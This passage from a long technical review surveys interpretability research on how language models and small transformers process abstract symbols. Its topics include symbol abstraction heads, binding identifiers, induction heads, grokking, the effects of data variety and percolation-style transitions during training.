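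On the letter strings, the retrieval heads only fetched a letter from the unfinished problem. Later parts of the network, outside the attention heads, then changed it to the next or previous letter. This may help explain why models did much worse with shuffled alphabets. A model could find the right rule and the right letter but then apply the ordinary alphabet in the last step. Nobody has tested this by patching a model while it works with a shuffled alphabet.

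### Thirteen models of different sizes

The second version of Yang and colleagues' study extended the ABA and ABB tests to 13 models, from 124 million to 72 billion parameters. With ten examples in the prompt, all nine Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect and had statistically significant heads of all three types. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had no robust symbol abstraction heads. Yang and colleagues suggest that symbolic mechanisms may emerge only above a certain model size or amount of training data.

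The table gives approximate scores for the strongest head of each type in each model, with ten examples in the prompt.

| Model | Attention heads in the model | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | 144 | None | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium (335M) | 384 | 0.15 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 720 | 0.04 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,200 | None | 4.8 | 2.4 |
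| Gemma-2 2B | 208 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 672 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 1,472 | 0.8 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,920 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,560 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The scores give little support to a threshold in model size. GPT-2 XL has 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, yet neither has a significant symbol abstraction head when the results for the two rules are averaged. In the other three families, the strongest abstraction heads have lower scores in the larger models. This doesn't show that larger models process roles less well, since the processing can be spread over more heads and logits may not be comparable between models. But the table gives no evidence that the mechanism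 gets stronger with model size within a family.

The apparent threshold falls between GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Gemma-2 2B. These models are close in size, but OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and Google released Gemma-2 in 2024, after developers had moved to much larger training sets and better training methods. Comparing the 13 models therefore cannot separate the effects of size and training. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, since Li and Webb found symbol abstraction heads in networks with the same design settings as GPT-2 Small, provided the networks were trained on varied enough ABA and ABB problems. The amount or variety of GPT-2's training data is a more likely explanation.

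Counting "significant" heads can also create a threshold. For each model, the researchers randomly swapped the measurements from before and after patching 5,000 times to estimate the scores chance would produce. They then set the cut-off so that the probability of even one head in the whole model passing it by chance was below 5%. A head with a real but weak effect can fall below this cut-off and count as absent. If abstraction heads gradually strengthened from one model to the next, the count could stay at zero and then rise quickly, much as exact-match scores do.

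The cut-off also becomes stricter as the number of heads increases. If the heads were independent, the probability of a given head passing by chance would be about 1 in 3,000 in GPT-2 Small and about 1 in 100,000 in Llama-3.1 70B. This makes it harder for heads in larger models to pass, so it cannot explain why those models passed and GPT-2 failed. But it makes the number of significant heads a poor measure of how much symbol processing a model does.

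GPT-2's symbolic induction and retrieval heads are harder to fit into the proposed account. In that account, symbolic induction heads receive roles from symbol abstraction heads, but GPT-2 XL has strong induction heads and no significant abstraction heads. Many weak abstraction heads might together supply the roles, or the induction heads might use a cruder signal. In either case, GPT-2 seems to be missing something early in the process rather than the whole process.

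### A working mechanism in a model that usually fails

Wessel's experiments show that a model can contain much of the mechanism and still get most answers wrong. Gemma-2 2B completed 17% of ABA problems correctly after one example, 93% after four and 99% after ten, but patching revealed heads of all three types after just one. Most of the leading heads stayed the same as Wessel added examples, but their effects grew. The score of the main symbolic induction head on ABB problems, for instance, rose from 0.9 to 7.4. None of the stages appeared suddenly. The results for Llama-3.1 8B were similar, and those for Qwen3 4B were noisier.

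Wessel then copied the outputs of these heads from a run with ten examples into a run with one, which raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. Some of that gain could come from copying the answer itself, since patching the retrieval heads alone raised accuracy to 67%. In a stricter test, Wessel patched only the symbolic induction heads, using outputs from a prompt with the same rule but completely different tokens. In Llama-3.1 8B, accuracy on ABA was 83% whether or not the tokens matched. In Gemma, different tokens produced about two-thirds of the improvement that matching tokens did, and in Qwen about half. Like the similarity measurements in Llama-3.1 70B, these results suggest that the heads' outputs mix role information with some information about particular tokens, in proportions that vary by model.

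The signal in Gemma grew most between two and four examples, where accuracy also rose fastest. The prompt changed here rather than the model's size, but the result shows how accuracy can rise steeply when an existing mechanism becomes stronger. Gemma's abstraction heads were detectable even when the model got five out of six ABA problems wrong. GPT-2's failure is therefore more informative, since low accuracy does not necessarily hide such heads.

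*Latent Concept Disentanglement* (2025) also found a difference of degree between two models of the same family. It examined how models use examples to work out a hidden relation, such as the one between a product and the city where its maker is headquartered. The 2-billion-parameter model had a much weaker and noisier version of the mechanism found in the 27-billion-parameter model. These tasks depend on stored facts, so they are a less direct test of arbitrary symbols, and two sizes are too few to show whether the change between them is sudden.

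### Binding identifiers

A retrieval head can use role A to find "ks" only if the model has recorded that "ks" has role A. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies how models keep such records. In one prompt, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model attaches one identifier to both "Alice" and "France" and another to both "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer, it looks for the country with the same identifier as Bob.

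They found that the identifier behaves like a vector added to the representation of the word. If f(a) represents country a, and b(k) is the identifier of pair k, the model's activity at that country is approximately

f(a) + b(k)

They estimated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over 500 prompts with different countries. They added this difference to the activity for France and subtracted it from the activity for Thailand, which should swap the identifiers. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy fell from at least 99% to 3% or less, because the model now gave Alice's city as Bangkok and Bob's as Paris. Swapping the people's identifiers as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

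Transformers keep a separate vector for each token, so adding vectors does not cause the binding problem here. The model adds one identifier to the vector for France and another to the vector for Thailand, so the identifiers stay separate.

The identifiers are not tied to countries. On a version of the task with three people, identifiers taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for identifiers estimated from the same task and 33% for guessing. Unlike symbols in a program, which are either the same or different, identifiers can be more or less similar. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two of them close together, the model confused the pairs and its accuracy fell towards 50%.

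Changing the identifiers had a more reliable effect in larger models in both the Pythia and LLaMA families, and Feng and Steinhardt observed the mechanism only in the larger ones. The Pythia comparison is better evidence for an effect of size than the contrast between GPT-2 and newer models, because all the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order. But a small model that cannot answer the questions would fail the test even if it had weak identifiers. The measure also counts only the model's top choice, so it cannot show whether the identifiers appeared suddenly or strengthened gradually.

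Models do not always use these identifiers. Tulu-13B, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, seemed to link the letters of multiple-choice options directly to the answers. Models in the original experiments also had only two or three pairs to keep apart. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to 20 and found that models combine several methods.

In a short example, the first prompt lists "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The second prompt lists "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activity at the last token of the second prompt into the first. If that activity points to the second pair in the list, the model should now answer "jam". If it points to Ann, the answer should be "ale", which she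 loves in the first list. If it points directly to the word "pie", the answer should be "pie".

The models used all three methods. They relied mostly on position for pairs near the beginning or end of a list. In the middle of a list of 20, position accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2 2B's behaviour, and the model relied more on the particular words. A formula combining the three methods matched the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. All nine models tested, from 2 to 72 billion parameters, used this mixture, so even the largest had not switched to a single abstract pointer that works regardless of the words.

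## Small models trained from scratch on symbol tasks

Researchers who train their own small networks can change one factor at a time, which they cannot do when they compare public models such as GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B. They can also follow a network throughout its training, and they know exactly which symbols it has seen.

These experiments have produced many sharp changes, of three kinds. Some occur within one network as it trains for more steps. Others appear when researchers compare networks trained on different data, or networks with different numbers of parameters. The 2022 definition of emergence combines all three under "scale". For example, if an ability appears suddenly after 5 billion tokens of training, a model trained on 3 billion tokens will lack it and one trained on 10 billion will have it, even if the two are the same size.

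### Induction heads

Induction heads form abruptly during training. Olsson and colleagues trained 34 transformers for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* and measured in-context learning by how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, the loss at the two positions differed by less than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference grew to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the right token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

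Induction heads formed during the same period. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the next position. The induction head can then find a position that follows an earlier copy of the current token. This requires at least two layers, and the one-layer models never acquired much in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single head could use information about both the current token and the one before it. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models made only of attention heads, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

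The change made some predictions worse. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, models became better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Models of many sizes ended up with about the same amount of in-context learning by this measure, so the jump came during training rather than with size, except for the difference between one layer and two. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, because Olsson and colleagues had only 15 snapshots from those models' training. The heads copy particular tokens, so their appearance does not show that a model has learned roles such as A and B.

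*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained small transformers to use labelled examples in the prompt, and the loss suddenly fell almost to zero as induction heads formed. First-layer heads had contributed directly to the answers earlier in training, but by the end, removing that contribution lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer and task in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They found that the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so an abrupt change can happen at a predictable time.

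### Grokking in modular arithmetic

Grokking is another sharp change over training time. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around after 112 like hours on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 55 + 71, which is 126 in ordinary arithmetic and 13 modulo 113. An untrained network starts with 113 unrelated symbols and has to learn from examples how they relate.

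The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and worked out how the network adds. It represents a number a as an angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the angles for a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score of

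cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. With only one value of k, some wrong answers come very close. If k is 14, for instance, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network used five values of k and added up the scores. With equal weights, the right answer would get 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would get only 1.4.

Once the researchers knew the method, they could track its development in earlier snapshots of the network. They removed everything except the five frequencies to test the general method by itself, then removed only those frequencies to test the network without it. Both measures changed smoothly before test accuracy jumped. According to Nanda and colleagues, the network first memorises the training pairs, then builds the general method alongside the memorised answers. Finally, weight decay, a part of training that shrinks weights, removes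 the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumps only in this last stage, when the general method is already in place.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes grokking as a move from rote memorisation to principled understanding. That fits the start and end of training, but the smooth internal measures show that the change was gradual. The researchers could define those measures only after they had analysed a trained network, so the measures would not have helped anyone predict the first case of grokking. Large language models also rarely see the same text thousands of times, so they are less likely to go through a long period of pure memorisation.

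### How varied data produces symbol abstraction heads

The modular addition network learned how 113 particular signs relate to each other, not a rule that works for any sign. To study such general rules, Li and Webb trained networks on ABA and ABB problems. Most of the networks had the same settings as GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers and about 86 million parameters. Each prompt contained one complete group and the first two tokens of another, as in "dax wug dax blick fep", and the network had to predict the sixth token.

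In one trained network, Li and Webb found three heads in an early layer that encoded the role of the third token, like the symbol abstraction heads in Llama-3.1 70B. Later layers used this information to choose between "blick" and "fep". These layers held the two tokens in separate parts of the network's activity. Under one of the rules, they swapped the tokens between these parts so that the right token was in the part that determines the answer.

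To find out whether a network relied on roles, Li and Webb averaged its activity at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts, and again over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens. Call the averages e_A and e_B. Because the tokens are the same in both sets, the difference between the averages reflects only the role. If z is the network's activity at the third token of a new ABA prompt, the researchers replaced it with

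z − e_A + e_B

in every layer. A network that relies on roles should then treat the group as ABB and answer "fep" instead of "blick". The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the answer changes to that of the other rule. A network that was merely confused might choose the other token half the time, so flip rates near 0% or 100% are the easiest to interpret.

Li and Webb varied the training data in four ways and measured the flip rate when each network first reached 95% accuracy.

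| What varied | Flip rate with less varied data | Flip rate with more varied data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 examples: near 0% | 100,000 examples: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0%; 100 tokens: 5% | 500 tokens or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules (vocabulary of 100) | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of tokens with a fixed role | All tokens: near 0% | No tokens: 98% |

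These changes occurred as the data varied, while the networks were all nearly the same size. It is hard to say how sharp the changes are. Li and Webb tested no vocabulary between 100 and 500 tokens, for example, so the flip rate could have jumped or climbed steadily in that range.

With 200 examples, the network had a low flip rate and also failed the test because almost every test problem included tokens it had never seen. The vocabulary in that experiment had 10,000 tokens, and 200 prompts can contain at most 800 of them.

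The networks with a vocabulary of 100 are more informative because they answered new problems correctly without relying on the role signal. A network could instead memorise which rule each complete group follows. With 50 tokens there are 4,900 possible groups, and each would appear about 400 times in Li and Webb's 2 million training prompts. With 10,000 tokens there are about 200 million groups, most of which would never appear, so memorising them would not help with new problems.

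Two of the comparisons are harder to interpret. The networks that learned ten rules also had longer patterns, such as ABCBA, so the number of rules was not the only difference. The experiment on fixed roles seems to have used a vocabulary of 100, but the vocabulary experiment found a flip rate of 5% at that size, not 98%. The two experiments used different amounts of training data, and Li and Webb may have measured at different points in training.

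Li and Webb also tested networks after reversing the fixed roles, so that tokens that had always been A were now B. Networks trained only on fixed roles failed with a vocabulary of 100 but answered correctly with a much larger one, although they had never seen any token in its new role. Training on many different tokens was enough to make them learn the pattern, even when a simpler cue was always available.

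With vocabularies of 50 and 100, the symbolic solution appeared abruptly, late in training. For a vocabulary of 50, the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps as the network needed to reach 95% accuracy. This is almost the reverse of modular addition, where the internal method developed smoothly and test accuracy jumped. In the symbol task, accuracy was already high when the internal method changed, so a benchmark would not have detected the shift. Weight decay cannot explain the change, because Li and Webb did not use it, though they did use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

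Li and Webb compared the 86-million-parameter network with one with only 0.53 million parameters, using a vocabulary of 50. The small network took longer to learn the task, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did, compared with 0% for the large one. Li and Webb think the small network had too little capacity for the shortcut. Two sizes and one task are not enough to establish a trend, but the result shows that more parameters do not always favour symbolic solutions. Size may matter in large language models partly because developers also train larger models on more varied text.

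The network's design mattered less than the data. Li and Webb removed three features of transformers that seemed useful for processing symbols, one at a time, and flip rates stayed at 90% or above. A 17-million-parameter network without attention reached 100% in all five training runs, though it needed about twice as many steps as the transformer to learn the task. The prompts always had the same layout, so this network never had to find a pattern at an unfamiliar position.

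Li and Webb found some of the same effects in a second task, in which networks had to link attributes to names. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", for example, the next word is "tall". They swapped the signals that mark the first and second pairs. These signals are much like the identifiers that Feng and Steinhardt had found in LLaMA. The rate at which the swap flipped the network's answer fell from 100% to 44% as more tokens became permanently names or permanently attributes, and it was 23% with a vocabulary of five.

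Of the three types of head found in Llama-3.1 70B, only symbol abstraction heads appeared in these networks. Li and Webb suspect that the other two, symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads, need a greater variety of rules to emerge. The tasks are also far simpler than ordinary text, so the experiments show that varied data can produce part of the mechanism, but not that it did so in any particular language model.

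### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Chance differences between training runs can also make an ability seem to jump as models get larger, because runs often fall into the two clusters that Zhao and colleagues found, successful runs and failed ones.

Suppose successful networks score 90% and failed ones score 0%, and the share of networks that succeed rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% across five network sizes. The average score rises evenly from 9% to 81%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90% around the middle size. Researchers who trained one network per size would see a single clean step from 0% to 90% about 57% of the time.

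The average can also jump if the share of successful runs rises quickly. Zhao and colleagues showed this by varying the training data for networks that turned statements into questions. The right question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that moves the first auxiliary verb will instead produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules, but some of the other sentences contained evidence for the right one. When 10% of the other sentences contained such evidence, the average score over 80 runs jumped from near 0% to about 80%, though some runs still learned the wrong rule and scored 0%.

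Larger networks in this task followed a rule more consistently, but not always the right rule. The scores of three-layer networks clustered around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and a few scored 0%.

Strict scoring alone does not explain the clusters. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The two clusters remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also found two clusters in the loss on multiple-choice questions in their experiments with Qwen2.5. These results count against the idea that a continuous metric will always turn a jump into a smooth curve.

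These results are also evidence against assuming that an ability first becomes possible at the size where performance jumps. In the addition task, some runs succeeded once networks had three layers or, when the number of layers was fixed, two heads per layer, but most runs failed until the networks were larger. There was a minimum size, but an experimenter with one run per size would probably have overestimated it.

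### A structure shared by several tasks

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) studied why several abilities sometimes improve together. They trained transformers on an artificial language with sentences like "tall man slowly walked to small building". The language had a grammar and limits on which words could go together, so a man could walk but a telephone could not. Each training step used new sentences, so training time and the amount of data increased together. The sharp changes in this study occurred as both increased, while model size stayed fixed.

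The network learned the grammar in about 100 steps. At around step 1,000, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Soon afterwards, its scores jumped on two narrower tasks, unscrambling sentences and writing sentences that contained certain words. The loss on these tasks fell at about the same time, so strict scoring was not the only cause of the jumps. Lubana and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent only if several tasks improve together because the model has learned a structure they share. The quantization model, by contrast, treats skills as independent.

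The network took longer to learn which descriptions fit which things. Lubana and colleagues explain this with percolation theory, which describes how separate clusters join as links form between them. If the training text describes a man as walking and as stoic, and a lawyer as walking, a network could infer that a lawyer can be stoic too, because the man connects "lawyer" to "stoic". When there are only a few links, most words belong to small, separate clusters. Once the number of links passes a threshold, one large cluster connects many of the words, and the network can infer many combinations it has never seen.

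For links placed at random between E things and K properties, the threshold is at about

√(E × K) links

The main experiment had 900 things and 18,000 properties, for which the theory predicts a transition at about 4,000 links out of 16 million possible pairs. It also predicts that four times as many properties should double the training needed to reach the transition. The transition in the network's judgements about which descriptions fit did shift this way. But for unscrambling sentences, the transition came about eight times later, and Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for that. They also tested only how the transition moves when the language changes, not whether it occurs at 4,000 links.

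In this theory, the largest cluster grows steadily after the threshold, so the curve should bend rather than jump. The results roughly matched this. The network's score on descriptions stayed flat at first, then climbed to 30–35%, whereas memorizing only the pairs it had seen would have given at most about 20%.

### Variables in short programs

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, followed a single transformer with 37.8 million parameters, so the sharp changes they found were over training time. The network read programs of 17 lines and had to give the value of a variable. A shorter program would be:

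```
a = 5
k = 2
j = k
w = j
#w:
```

The last line is a query for the value of w, which is 2 because w equals j, j equals k, and k is 2. The programs required up to four such steps and also contained irrelevant chains of variables.

In the first 800 steps, the network learned only that the answer is a number, and it was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% by step 1,200, as it learned to give the number on the first line of the program, or sometimes the second. These shortcuts were often right in the training programs, though in the example above the first line would give the wrong answer, 5. A second, much slower rise began around step 14,000 and eventually took accuracy above 99.9%. It seems to have taken up to 20,000 steps.

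Wu and colleagues used activation patching to see how the final network found its answers. They changed the number at the start of a chain and copied the resulting activity into the original run, one position at a time. The number's value moved from line to line along the chain as it passed through the layers. One attention head helped with both the second and third steps, which suggests the network used a similar representation for each. The network also kept numbers and variable names in separate parts of its activity, and swapping only the part for numbers changed the answer as expected 92% of the time.

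At the end of training, the network still used its shortcut when the answer was on the first line, moving the number straight to the end. It followed the chain only when the shortcut would have failed. Earlier snapshots show that the mechanism for short chains developed before the one for longer chains. The second rise in accuracy therefore combined several changes that happened at different times, and the network reached high accuracy without using one general method for every program. The experiment used the same 26 letters as variables throughout, so it does not show whether the network could have used a new symbol.

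*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, by Noah Hong and Tao Hong, reports a sharp change during training in an even smaller model. Their 3.6-million-parameter transformer learned to generate Shakespeare-style text one character at a time. They tracked its average word length, the number of real and non-existent words it produced, and the variety of its vocabulary. These measures indicated a distinct transition early in training, when the model began producing coherent words instead of fragments, but the transition was not visible in the loss curves.

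The study is good evidence that a model's writing can change rapidly while its loss changes smoothly, but it is weaker evidence of a sudden change inside the model. A word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so gradual improvement on individual letters can look like a sudden jump in correct words. Learning to spell also differs from learning to use arbitrary symbols.

### Tokens never seen in training

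A rule for arbitrary symbols should work even for a symbol that was not in a network's training data. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with logic problems. For example, a network might be given the rule "If A then B" and the fact A, and have to determine whether B is true. The network wrote out its reasoning before answering. The researchers trained transformers with 60 to 75 million parameters on problems that used 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 different symbols, and reserved 100 other tokens for testing.

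All the networks did well with familiar symbols, but the standard transformer failed when even one symbol was new. It left the new symbol out of its reasoning or replaced it with a familiar one. The new symbol had never been the correct next token during training, so the network had learned not to write it. Similarly, Marcus describes a network that answers 1110 when given 1111 because the last digit was always 0 in training.

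Problems with several new symbols were harder still, because the network could barely tell them apart. These transformers have one vector for each token, which they use both to read the token and to calculate its probability as the next token. During training, the vectors of tokens that never appear become nearly identical. Lazić and colleagues prove that, with a simple training method, each step multiplies the distance between two such vectors by at most

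1 − λη + ηr²p

Here λ is the strength of weight decay, η is the size of the training step, r is the greatest length of the vector from which the network calculates its output, and p is the highest probability it gives to either token. As the network learns that these tokens never come next, p approaches zero and the factor falls below 1. For example, if λη is 0.001 and p is zero, the distance falls to less than 1% of its starting value after 5,000 steps. The experiments used a more complicated training method, but the networks' vectors also became much more alike, even without weight decay.

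The researchers then added attention heads that could copy a token directly from the prompt to the output. This helped with a single new symbol, provided the training problems had used enough different symbols. Networks trained on 600 or more symbols succeeded early in training, but only the one trained on 9,600 kept the ability. The variety of the data determined whether a network lost the ability as training continued, which is the reverse of grokking. Someone who tested only the finished networks might conclude that those that lost the ability had never had it.

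Copying did not help when all the symbols were new, however many the network had trained on. Networks could solve problems made entirely of new symbols when the training symbols were varied enough and the researchers kept the token vectors distinct, either by leaving them at their random starting values or by resetting them every 100 steps. The copying heads then reduced the variety needed. This suggests that the networks could learn the logical procedure, but that ordinary training left them unable to recognise and write the new symbols.

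Made-up words in a prompt usually avoid this problem, because a language model splits a word like "blick" into tokens that it has seen many times. But some models have unused tokens, including Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 that developers can use for their own purposes. Lazić and colleagues measured how similar the vectors of these tokens were, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The average was 0.78 in the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.33 with 4 billion, 0.23 with 12 billion and 0.24 with 27 billion, compared with less than 0.1 for ordinary tokens. Most of the drop is between the two smallest models, though the larger models also have longer vectors. When the researchers finetuned the smallest model on logic problems, it reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps with letters or adjectives as symbols, but needed about 5,000 steps with the unused tokens.
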